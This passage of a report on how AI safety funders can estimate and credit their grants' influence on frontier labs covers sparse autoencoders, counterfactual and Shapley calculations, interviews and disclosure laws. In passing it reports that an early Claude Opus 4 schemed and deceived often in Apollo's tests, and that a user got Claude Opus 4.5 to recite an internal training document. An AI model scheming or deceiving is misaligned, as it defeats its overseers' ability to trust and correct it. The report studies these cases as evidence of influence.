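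A funder also needs to update its count later, because people change jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how top researchers keep moving between the leading labs despite enormous pay. People leave government too. Jay Bailey, another MATS alumnus, used to work at UK AISI and is now at Arcadia Impact, which maintains the institute's library of tests. An updated list would show Bailey as a non-profit employee instead of a government hire, though Bailey's work may be just as useful to the government as before.

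*Impact Analyst* (2026), a MATS job advertisement updated in September, says that the organisation directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards safety research but that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". The new analyst will measure "counterfactual, marginal impact — not raw outcome counts", and will arrange for a random sample of informed evaluators to review the data. Kidd has written that an independent analysis would be better than an internal one, and that he would pay for it himself if that weren't an obvious conflict of interest.

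Funders could make either analysis much easier by asking MATS to record what every applicant, including those it rejects, was doing when they applied and what other offers they had. Applicants can answer that in a minute, but a researcher who has spent three years at a lab may not remember how likely they were to get there without help.

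## Working out what part the grant played

A lab can use a funded output every day even if the grant made no difference. The lab might have produced something similar itself. The grantee might have done the work with other funding, or with none. If several funders paid, each may be claiming the whole result. These problems need different evidence, and a funder that treats them as one problem usually ends up with a single vague discount, such as "we'll claim half", which nobody can check.

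### Two teams and one method

Sparse autoencoders are a good test case for whether a lab needed outside work, because Anthropic and a group of grantees published papers on them within about a month of each other.

The method is meant to make a language model's internal activity readable. At any point, that activity is a list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron, and single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's paper on the method, describes one neuron that responded to all of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason for such mixed responses is *superposition*, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

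A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to undo this. It converts the list of numbers, x, into a longer list, c, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from c. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many entries of c at once, and α sets the balance between them. If training succeeds, each entry of c (a "feature") should correspond to something a person can recognise. One of the features that Cunningham's group found responded only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next.

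Anthropic had described superposition in 2022 and listed three ways to deal with it, including dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge then tried the idea at Conjecture, an AI start-up. They made artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions, so they knew the right answer, and a sparse autoencoder recovered almost all of the features. Their results on a real language model were much less clear. Their write-up, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, thanks Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for comments.

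By the spring, Anthropic's researchers were focusing on dictionary learning and building the infrastructure for a large study, as they wrote in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Outside the lab, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith repeated Conjecture's experiment on artificial data. In *Replication*, they released their code because Conjecture's was proprietary, and mentioned that Bricken, by then at Anthropic, had repeated the experiment too.

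| Date | Who | What they did | Who paid, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic | Described superposition and suggested dictionary learning | Anthropic |
| 2022 | Conjecture | Recovered known features from artificial data | Conjecture; no grant named |
| May 2023 | Anthropic | Announced that it was focusing on dictionary learning | Anthropic |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Found readable features in two small public models | Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and MATS, with credits from OpenAI and computing from CoreWeave |
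| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Found thousands of readable features in a one-layer model | Anthropic |

The two teams had some contact. Sharkey, who had moved to Apollo Research, co-wrote the September paper and had commented on Anthropic's plans. But both sides describe the work as parallel. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's group with concentrating on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had been exploring as one of several approaches. They called the work of Cunningham's group "a parallel investigation" motivated by Anthropic's 2022 paper. A member of Cunningham's group wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both teams followed Sharkey's report, but didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic.

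### What the outside grants can claim

The clearest outside influence on Anthropic was therefore Conjecture's report, which doesn't name a grant. The foundations' money supported the September paper, but Anthropic had committed to dictionary learning four months before the paper came out.

The grantees could still have influenced a narrower choice, Anthropic's decision to use sparse autoencoders instead of older kinds of dictionary learning. In May, Anthropic's researchers liked the idea of sparse autoencoders but found them fragile. By October they had chosen them. Cunningham's group had been publishing interim results, which might have helped persuade Anthropic. But Anthropic gave other reasons, which were that autoencoders could handle very large datasets and that the older methods might find patterns the language model itself couldn't use. Bricken could probably settle the question in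 an email.

The grantees' best claim is that they independently confirmed the method and extended it. They trained their autoencoders on 10 million tokens (short pieces of text), compared with Anthropic's 8 billion. But they studied models with up to 24 layers, while Anthropic's had one, and Anthropic cited their results as a sign that the method might work on larger models. The grantees also kept a public version of the work going. Sharkey's group wrote in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* that it had found little time for the project since its first report.

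The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives mostly small grants, many to individual researchers, described its own part fairly carefully. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, wrote that the grantees' work was "quite similar to research later published by Anthropic", which doesn't claim that the work influenced Anthropic. They also reported an objection from a senior figure in technical AI safety, who thought Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because only Anthropic had produced enough evidence to justify others building on the method. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing.

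If the objection is right, the field would have lost little without the grants. Even if it is wrong, Anthropic would almost certainly have published its paper without them. The fund can say that it helped pay for an independent confirmation of a method Anthropic was already developing. A reasonable guess is that the grants got Anthropic the method at most a few months sooner, and possibly no sooner at all.

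The grants may have mattered more through the people they supported. Zhang believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers. Anthropic (2024) estimated that the field of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how models compute their answers, had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on its own team. In a field that small, a few extra trained people could matter more than one extra paper. But the size of Anthropic's team is also a reason to think it could have developed the method alone.

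Sparse autoencoders have since lost some of their appeal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team once had two main goals, to scale them to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In 2025 the team tested whether they helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that they did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, and the team made basic research on them a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, matched their results on several tasks with simpler methods, though they didn't rule out that sparse autoencoders could be useful elsewhere. By December, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and had replicated Anthropic's 2023 results as an outsider, was explaining a wider change of direction. He wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic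 Interpretability* (2025) that the team now prefers work that it can check against concrete safety goals on today's models.

A result from February 2026 is more worrying because it concerns the original claim. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers again used artificial data with known features. Their autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. On real models, autoencoders with partly random settings produced features about as interpretable as those from fully trained ones. Research still continues: *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites several new papers that use the method, and Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimates that 50 to 100 full-time researchers work in the area. A funder that listed sparse autoencoders among its successes in 2024 should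 therefore revise the entry, because the work it shares credit for now looks less valuable.

### How often labs write the influential papers

Before studying a particular case, a tracer would benefit from a base rate for how often the ideas that labs use come from inside labs. Nobody seems to have measured this. The nearest substitute is data on who writes the most-cited papers.

A 2026 analysis of 521 AI safety papers and blog posts found that 36.3% of those with a known affiliation had at least one author at a frontier lab. Among the highly cited ones, meaning the top quarter by citations per year, the share was 52.0%. About 30% of the papers with a lab author were highly cited, compared with about 16% of the rest. One lab author is enough for a paper to count as a lab's, so some of these papers could be mainly the work of grantees.

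Companies have a similar lead in a much larger dataset. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

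Strauss and colleagues found that, after controlling for topic, the odds of a paper being among the most cited 1% were about 4.5 times higher for the companies. This estimate probably understates the companies' lead, because the data omit a paper by OpenAI staff with 13,000 citations and the researchers didn't collect papers from Meta's website. But the study also doesn't cover nonprofits such as METR or SecureBio, which receive much of the philanthropic money.

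A lab's papers would attract citations even if the ideas in them were ordinary, because people want to know what the makers of the best-known models are doing. Strauss and colleagues point out that citation counts don't measure originality, and that companies often refine concepts that universities established. Unpublished research inside labs gets no citations. So the 52% figure supports little more than a starting guess that a lab's practice is about as likely to have come from inside the lab as from outside. A funder could get a much better base rate by choosing 20 practices at random from recent system cards and tracing each one to its origin.

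### Whether the grantee needed this grant

Sometimes the funder's records show that most of the work didn't depend on the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $40,000 to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid for a project on *activation addition*, which steers a model by adding a pattern to its internal activity. Zhang and colleagues at the fund explain that the researchers had already finished the main work and described it online, and that the grant paid for turning it into academic papers. If a lab now steers its models this way, the fund can claim at most that the papers helped the lab notice or trust the idea.

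In another case, the Long-Term Future Fund was considering a one-year stipend for a biosecurity researcher when the applicant found most of the money elsewhere. The fund paid the remaining $17,000. Because another funder actually paid, there is unusually good evidence that most of the research would have gone ahead without the fund, which can fairly claim credit only for what its $17,000 added.

A grant's stated purpose can also differ from what it paid for. The fund had supported Logan Smith with $40,000 every six months for two years, and it lists the grant as a stipend for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers. Smith spent some of the time it paid for on sparse autoencoders. The fund deserves credit for supporting a researcher who could change direction, but not for choosing the method.

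Usually the only evidence is what grantees think they would have done without the grant. When MATS, a research fellowship, surveyed its alumni in 2024, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Separate figures for the two answers would be more useful, because "possibly" could mean a 10% chance. Alumni also had reason to answer favourably about a programme that had paid them. Their claims about timing were more modest, with 10% saying that MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months and 14% saying by one to six months.

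One outcome in the same survey was the founding of Timaeus, a research group that Manifund presents as a success of its own grants. The respondent thought a similar research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. That answer should reduce the credit that both Manifund and MATS claim.

### When the lab would have built its own test later

Often the most likely alternative to a grant is that the lab would have done the same thing later. Suppose a grantee releases a test and a lab starts using it at once. Without the grantee, there is a 60% chance that the lab would have built an equally good test nine months later, and a 40% chance that it would never have built one. Either test would become too easy for models 24 months after the grantee's release, slightly longer than Cybench lasted before a model completed every task.

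If the lab would have built its own, the grantee's work gave it nine extra months of testing. Otherwise the work gave it all 24. The expected gain is

0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 24 = 15 months

or about 63% of the use that a tracer would observe. The table shows how much this depends on the guesses.

| Chance the lab would have built a test | Delay | Useful life | Expected gain | Share of observed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
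| 60% | 9 months | 24 months | 15 months | 63% |
| 90% | 9 months | 24 months | 10.5 months | 44% |
| 30% | 9 months | 24 months | 19.5 months | 81% |
| 60% | 3 months | 24 months | 11.4 months | 48% |
| 60% | 18 months | 24 months | 20.4 months | 85% |
| 60% | 9 months | 12 months | 10.2 months | 85% |

In the original example, 9.6 of the 15 months come from the 40% chance that the lab would never have built a test. A funder should therefore put most of its effort into estimating that chance, though people more naturally argue about the length of the delay. For a lab that had publicly promised to test for the danger, 40% is probably much too high.

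The lab's version might also have been more or less useful than the grantee's test. If it had been half as useful, the expected gain would rise to 19.5 months. If it had been 20% more useful, because the lab's staff knew exactly what they needed, the gain would fall to 13.2 months. In that case the grantee's test would have been slightly harmful after the ninth month, because the lab would have used it instead of building something better.

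The grant's effect has to be estimated separately for each user, because a large lab might have built a substitute within months, while a small government team might have had nothing for two years. If a lab would certainly have built the test itself, part of the grant only saved a rich company money. But an outside test can also let people compare labs, which labs' own tests can't do, although it is less useful for this if labs run different versions, as they did with the VCT.

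All this assumes that the grantee's work depended on the grant. If there is a 50% chance that the grantee would have found other money and finished on the same date, the grant's expected contribution is 7.5 months instead of 15. A funder should report the result as a range and show the guesses behind it, so that a reader who disagrees with one can redo the calculation.

### Dividing the credit between funders

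Suppose two foundations each pay half the cost of a test, and the grantee couldn't have built it with only one grant. Each foundation can truthfully say that the whole result depended on its grant, so their claims add up to 200%.

Now suppose that either foundation would have paid the full cost. If one had refused, the other would have paid, and the test would still exist. Neither can claim any credit, so their claims add up to zero, even though somebody had to pay for the test.

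These answers correctly describe what would have happened if one funder had withdrawn while the other behaved as expected, but they can't serve as shares of a total. To divide a total, economists often use the *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. If the funders joined the project one at a time, each could be credited with whatever it added on joining. A funder's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining.

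With two funders, A and B, there are only two orders.

| | A arrives first | B arrives first | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | A adds 0, B adds 1 | B adds 0, A adds 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Either is enough | A adds 1, B adds 0 | B adds 1, A adds 0 | 50% | 50% |

The shares now add up to 100% in both cases, which prevents double counting in a report on the whole field. But the Shapley value is the same whether both funders are necessary or either is enough, and the two cases call for opposite decisions. If both are necessary, withdrawing would end the project, whereas if either is enough, one of them could spend its money elsewhere without harming the project. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant should therefore ask what would happen if it left, and use the Shapley value only to divide credit for past work.

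The VCT is a harder case because nobody appears to have published a full list of who paid for it. The Frontier Model Forum has confirmed the AI Safety Fund's grant. SecureBio also had general funding that may have gone into the test, and the Center for AI Safety presumably contributed staff time. Three contributors can arrive in six different orders, and each one's share of the credit depends on what the project needed.

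| What the VCT needed | AI Safety Fund | SecureBio's general funding | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three contributors | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The fund's grant, plus either of the others | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| The center's help, plus money from either source | 17% | 17% | 67% |

In the middle row, the fund completes the project when it arrives second or third, which happens in four of the six orders. In the other two, the fund arrives first and the project is completed by the next to arrive, which is the general funding in one order and the center in the other.

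The AI Safety Fund's share could be anything from a sixth to two-thirds, and the public record gives little reason to prefer one row over another. SecureBio could narrow this down by saying whether it would have built the VCT with its general funding if the AI Safety Fund had refused the grant. Its original budget would also help, especially if it listed other sources of money.

The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. If SecureBio's own staff were as necessary as the three contributors in the first row, each share would fall from 33% to 25%. Counting a lab too, since the research could not have been used without one, would reduce each share to 20%. Counting each of the AI Safety Fund's donors separately would increase their combined share for no good reason, so it makes more sense to count the fund once and divide its share in proportion to what each donor paid. Grant size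 doesn't otherwise affect the calculation, so a $10,000 grant and a $1 million grant get equal shares if the project needed both.

Some backers of the September 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders also fund each other. Open Philanthropy supported the authors and was a major funder of MATS, which supported them too. Adding up the funders' lists of successes could therefore count the same money twice.

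A funder also should not apply every discount in turn. If it reduces the 15 months in the earlier example to 7.5 because another foundation might have paid, then halves that again because two foundations shared the cost, it has counted the other foundation twice. It should either estimate what its own withdrawal would have changed or divide the full 15 months among the contributors.

For most public reports, a plain statement is better than a percentage. A funder might write: "We paid $400,000 of the $1.2 million cost of this test. Two other funders paid the rest, and four labs have used the test." Readers can then compare the whole result with the whole cost, and the funder doesn't have to claim to know what the other funders would have done.

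### Finding evidence about what would have happened

Labs sometimes publish their plans, and a plan that predates the grantee's work is some of the best evidence that the lab would have gone ahead anyway. Anthropic's interpretability team has published its plans repeatedly, including in the May 2023 update and in a list of three areas it meant to focus on over the following months. Job advertisements and promises in safety frameworks can serve the same purpose. However, a plan doesn't show that the lab would have succeeded or how long it would have taken.

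A plan may also already reflect the grantee's influence. Anthropic's update appeared after Conjecture's report but before the September paper, and Sharkey had commented on the work the update described. The tracer should compare the date of the plan with the date the lab first heard about the research, which may be months before publication.

When two teams reach the same result at about the same time, that usually suggests neither was essential. But both may have depended on the same earlier work. The teams behind the two sparse autoencoder papers probably didn't need each other, though both might have taken longer without Conjecture's report. A funder that finds near-simultaneous results should look for earlier work that both teams had read, since a grant for that work may have mattered much more than a grant to either team.

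Rejected applicants can show how often people manage without a grant, and the Long-Term Future Fund has a particularly useful set of them. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023), but only 19.3% over the following 11 months. Zhang and colleagues at the fund explain that it raised its standards because it was short of money. Standards peaked around September 2023 and had returned to roughly their early 2023 level by the time of the report. Some applicants rejected that September would therefore have received a grant if they had applied a few months earlier or later.

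Suppose the fund finds 40 of these people and 40 similar applicants it supported. If 32 of the supported group finished their projects, compared with 14 of the rejected group, the difference is 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26 to 64. The grants would then have been responsible for a little over half of the supported group's finished projects. Rejected projects that another funder rescued should stay in the count, because a rescue is part of what can happen when this fund rejects an application. The fund would have to do most of this research itself, since outsiders don't know whom it rejected, and it would still need to find out which finished projects a lab had used.

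Accounts from lab staff are the most direct evidence, but the usual acknowledgements are not very informative. Researchers thank people generously in papers because it is polite and easy, while a company's announcements may not mention outsiders at all. Bricken and colleagues' statement about Sharkey's group is more useful than most because it contrasts Anthropic, which had been exploring several approaches, with Sharkey's group, which had concentrated on one.

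A funder can ask what the lab would have used instead of the funded work, who would have built the alternative, and what that person would have had to stop doing. It helps to ask two people separately, including an engineer who would have had to do the work. A manager may say the lab would have built its own test in a month, when the engineer knows it had been on the to-do list for a year.

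## Looking for influence that left no public record

If outside grantees influenced Anthropic's choice of sparse autoencoders, they may have done so in conversations that nobody wrote up. Other uses of funded research leave even less evidence. A lab may keep a test or a piece of advice confidential, use a method it never publishes, adopt an idea without citing the source, or decide against a harmful step without announcing it. The cases below all became public later, but none proves that an outside group changed what a lab did.

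### How influence stays hidden

Testing an unreleased model often requires confidentiality. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff refer to such models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model writes. METR warns its staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information. Anyone tracing the influence of research therefore learns almost nothing if METR declines to discuss a lab.

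Some of this confidential testing became public because METR had agreed terms that let it publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), along with private information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then chose which of its secrets METR could disclose, but none could veto the public report.

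Any company could have dropped out without METR mentioning it, so outsiders can't tell whether more than four companies started. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor very relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected such choices. The report proves that four labs let METR test their internal models, but it would take a separate record to show that a lab changed a safeguard as a result.

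Advice can be harder to trace than a test. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research the same access as an employee, citing a comment on Greenblatt's page on the forum LessWrong. Someone with that access could influence experiments through conversations that neither side writes down.

Labs may also leave their methods unpublished for commercial or security reasons, or just because they don't want to write a paper. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI over two and a half years, and warned that the count would miss unpublished research.

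In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long internal training document about its character and values. Weiss regenerated the text ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthesis, which suggested that the model had memorised it (Willison, 2025). Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Anthropic published the full version in January 2026, as Willison (2026) described in *Claude's new constitution*.

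The document was Anthropic's own work, so it isn't a funder's success. But if a grantee's research had influenced it, the grantee couldn't have searched it for evidence of that until Weiss found it. SecureBio's unconfirmed claim about training-data filters may be a similar case.

A possible example of an idea absorbed without citation comes from OpenAI. In January 2016 its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He was discussing a blog post sent by an outsider, which argued that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI. OpenAI released the email eight years later while fighting a lawsuit from Musk, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails*.

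No citation search would have connected that blog post to OpenAI. Even the email is limited evidence that the post had influence, because Sutskever may have held the same view before reading it, and OpenAI later had commercial reasons to publish less. No funder appears to have paid for the post.

Influence is hardest to trace when it keeps a lab from taking a harmful step, because there is no event to investigate. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card in May 2025. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google and OpenAI had recently faced criticism for late or missing system cards, so the same advice to another company might have stayed private.

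The card doesn't show that Apollo stopped a dangerous release. Anthropic wrote that its own staff had largely seen the same problems, and it blamed most of them on the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which had not yet been corrected. Anthropic may never have planned to release that version, and it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final one. Apollo's test rates as "tried" on the uptake scale. Anthropic had hired Apollo for the work, so a foundation that funded Apollo's earlier papers could claim only that Anthropic had bought a test based largely on the methods in those papers.

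### Asking people who know

Few hidden uses will surface through a lawsuit or a leak, so funders usually have to ask people. The best interviewees saw what happened and have nothing to gain from their answers. Current lab staff may want a job with the funder or want a friendly outside group to keep its grant. Engineers who built an in-house alternative may play down the outside work. Former employees who have left the field have fewer such motives, though they may still own shares in the lab or have signed a confidentiality agreement. Interviews can establish who knew of the work and roughly when, but interviewees can only guess what the lab would have done without it.

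Evaluators of aid programmes can reduce polite agreement from interviewees by using "double blindfolded" interviews, described in BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative impact assessment protocol*, in which neither the interviewer nor the interviewee knows which programme is being evaluated. *Managing relationships in qualitative impact evaluation*, by Goshu, Mvula and colleagues, describes a trial in Ethiopia and Malawi in which the evaluators revealed the programme in stages after the interviews, as a cross-check.

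At a lab, an interviewer who hasn't seen the list of grants could ask how the team's tests for deception have changed over two years, and what led to each change. The interviewer would then show a list of papers, and name the grantee only at the end. The list should include one paper published after the changes. If three of ten interviewees say this paper influenced the changes, the funder should put little trust in their other answers about the list.

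When somebody names the grantee's work before seeing the list, that is good evidence that they associate it with the change, though they may be wrong about the cause. BetterEvaluation's *Causal Pathways introductory session* (2024) explains that the method relies on people's own accounts of why something changed and needs no control group. The method also misses ideas that people have absorbed and forgotten. AI safety is a small field, so an interviewee may guess within minutes which funder is asking. The University of Bath's *Evaluating social and development interventions using the Qualitative Impact Protocol (QuIP)* mentions a debate over the ethics of blinded interviews. A reasonable precaution is to tell interviewees at the start that they will learn who the funder is, and to let them withdraw their answers afterwards.

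A funder can ask a named person at the lab for a confidential reference, confirming in writing that the lab used a particular output and stating on which model and when. The reference can justify a grade if the person was in a position to know. Readers outside the funder can't check it, but the funder can let an independent reviewer read the references and publish the result, such as "six confirmed uses, all six references read by the reviewer".

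Private memos are useful mainly because they are dated. A grantee who briefs a lab could write down the same day what they recommended and how the staff responded. They could then publish the memo's cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file, so they can later prove that nobody altered it. The hash proves that the text existed by that date, but not that the account is accurate or that the lab acted on the advice. The grantee should also disclose how many memos they have written, because someone with 50 private memos could reveal only the two that turned out well.

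### What funders know and outsiders don't

Large funders already have a lot of this evidence. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that its staff benefit from "special funder access to private information about grantees and grantee impacts". The post was advertising jobs and presented this access as one of their attractions.

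A grantee can tell its main funder which lab licensed a dataset, or that a promising collaboration failed, even if it couldn't publish either fact. The funder can then renew a grant whose results outsiders can't see, or end one that only looks successful. It can also compare what many grantees say about the same lab.

Nobody else can check claims that rest on private information. Much of that information presumably comes from grantees, who want their grants renewed, and outside readers who might notice an exaggeration never see it. The information can also go out of date. In the discussion of the post, one of Coefficient Giving's team leaders wrote that the organization couldn't investigate every grantee's new funding claims every few months.

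Secrecy affects other funders too. The same team leader had "specific information" that reduced their confidence in some groups the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported. They wondered whether that fund's grantmakers would have decided differently with more time and context. Another participant suggested sharing more with the fund. Until then, two funders may reach opposite conclusions about a grantee without donors or the grantee knowing why.

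A funder can partly solve this problem without breaking confidences. For example, it could report that it traced 60 grants and found public evidence of use for nine and private evidence for another seven, and let an outside reviewer read the private evidence. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, but they would know how many of the reported cases depended on that trust.

### Estimating how many uses are missing

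Interviews can also help estimate how many uses the tracer hasn't found, through a method from ecology called *capture–recapture*. To estimate how many turtles live in a lake, researchers catch some, mark and release them, then see what share of a second catch is marked. Public health researchers do the same with lists of cases. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, for example, compares official death records for 2015 with a list of 1,086 deaths compiled from news reports. Among the deaths that could be matched, official records attributed only about 45% to law enforcement.

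Suppose documents reveal 20 uses of a funder's research and interviews reveal 15, with 10 appearing in both. The tracer has found 25 different uses. The interviews picked up 10 of the 20 documented uses, or half. If they picked up half of all uses, the total is

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

so five are missing. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* gives a formula for the missing cases alone: multiply the number found only in the first source by the number found only in the second, and divide by the number found in both. Here that is 10 × 5 ÷ 10, which is also five. With counts this small, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 26 to the mid-40s.

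The estimate depends on recognising when two reports describe the same use. If an engineer mentions "the virology questions" and the tracer doesn't realise that this means the VCT, the tracer will undercount the overlap. Missing two such matches would reduce the count to eight and raise the estimate to about 38.

A more serious problem is that documents and interviews tend to cover the same famous cases. Labs write about their best-known tests, and staff remember them. The interviews then seem more thorough than they are, because the tracer checks them against the cases staff remember most easily. The table splits the same 25 uses into famous and obscure ones.

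| Uses | In documents | In interviews | In both | Found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Famous | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Obscure | 10 | 7 | 2 | 15 | 35 |

The interviews found eight of the ten famous uses in the documents, but only two of the ten obscure ones. Estimating the two groups separately gives a total of 45 uses, which means the tracer has missed about 20 instead of five. Even this estimate is unreliable, because it depends on just two obscure uses appearing in both the interviews and the documents. If one of those matches were a mistake, the estimate for obscure uses would double from 35 to 70.

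Disease surveillance has the same weakness. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* warns that doctors are more likely to report severe cases, which can make the estimated total too low and the official records look more complete than they are. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* uses a formula meant to give a lower bound, partly because mild cases often go unreported. A funder should likewise present its estimate as a minimum.

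The two searches should also be separate, so a second person who hasn't seen the documents should do the interviews. Reading the documents first to plan the interviews makes sense when tracing a law, but for this estimate it would make the interviewer more likely to hear about uses already on the list. A third source, such as contracts or licences, would help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three so that researchers can test whether the sources depend on each other. A news story based on a system card doesn't count as a separate source.

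No version of the calculation can estimate uses that neither source could reveal. If a lab uses a method in secret and forbids every employee to discuss it, the method will be missing from both lists. The counts would be 20, 15 and 10 whether there were no such uses or a hundred. The estimate also doesn't identify the missing uses, so a funder that calculates that five are missing can't credit any of them to a particular grantee.

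### When silence should count against a grant

Funders sometimes argue that a lack of public evidence shouldn't count against a grant, because nobody should expect such evidence for their most important work. For some grants that is correct. Suppose a funder pays a group to advise labs in confidence, and estimates before searching a 20% chance that the advice changed a decision. If the advice did change a decision, there is a 5% chance that the public record would show it. If it didn't, there is a 1% chance that the record would contain something that looks like evidence. Finding nothing lowers the estimate only from 20% to about 19%.

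But finding no public mention doesn't raise the estimate either. It started at 20% and is still about that, which may be enough to justify a cheap grant but not to tell donors that the advice worked. If a public mention would raise the funder's confidence, finding none has to lower it, at least slightly. A funder that makes the common mistake of counting mentions as successes and silence as neutral will become more confident of its influence whether or not it has any.

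The argument that research was used privately is sound if the funder can explain, before searching, why that use would be secret, for example because of a signed confidentiality agreement. It is much less convincing if the funder suggests that labs must be running a benchmark privately only after failing to find it in system cards, since labs usually report the scores of their main safety tests.

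A claim of unrecorded influence becomes impossible to refute when the funder explains away every denial. Suppose a lab's head of testing, who would have known, says in confidence that the grantee's work made no difference. If the funder replies that the staff must have absorbed the idea without noticing, no answer from anyone could count against the grant. Claims that research prevented a harmful step are especially prone to this, because neither the use of the research nor the harm can be observed. To prevent it, the funder should name in advance the people whose denial it would accept.

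A funder can also test many claims of hidden influence together. Suppose it believes that 40 of its grants had hidden influence, and that each instance has a 10% chance of coming to light within five years through a departing employee, a court case or a new disclosure. It should expect about four to surface. If the instances are independent, the chance that none will is only about 1.5%, so if none did, that would be strong evidence that the funder had overestimated its influence, the chance of that influence coming to light, or both.

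### What new laws and internal models change

Disclosure laws make a developer's silence about outside research more informative in some cases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they deploy a new frontier model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the reports must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The two laws require identical frameworks and reports, so New York's will give funders little new to read.

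A developer might be able to comply with the law by writing that outside experts had tested the model, without naming them. Even that would give a tracer a model, a date and a question to ask. Suppose a tracer thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab used an outside group's test. If there is a 30% chance that such use would be disclosed, a search that finds nothing lowers the estimate to 15%. If the law raised the chance of disclosure to 60%, the same search would lower it to 9%.

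Developers may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security from the documents they publish. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. A tracer should record these notices, because a declared redaction in the section on outside testing is a better reason to ask questions than a document that never mentions outside testing. A bill published by the New York State Senate would require an outside verifier to check each year whether redactions were lawful, but we found no evidence that it has become law.

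Both laws make much less public about models that a lab keeps for its own use. The public report is due when a developer deploys a model, so a model that never leaves the company may not have a report. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but lets them do so confidentially. State officials may therefore learn about a test that the grantee's funder never hears of.

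A lab's decisions about internal use can matter as much as its decisions about releases. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra and similar models that can block a model before staff start using it. If a funded test stopped a model at that stage, there might be no system card to record it. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and that they share some of the information only with regulators.

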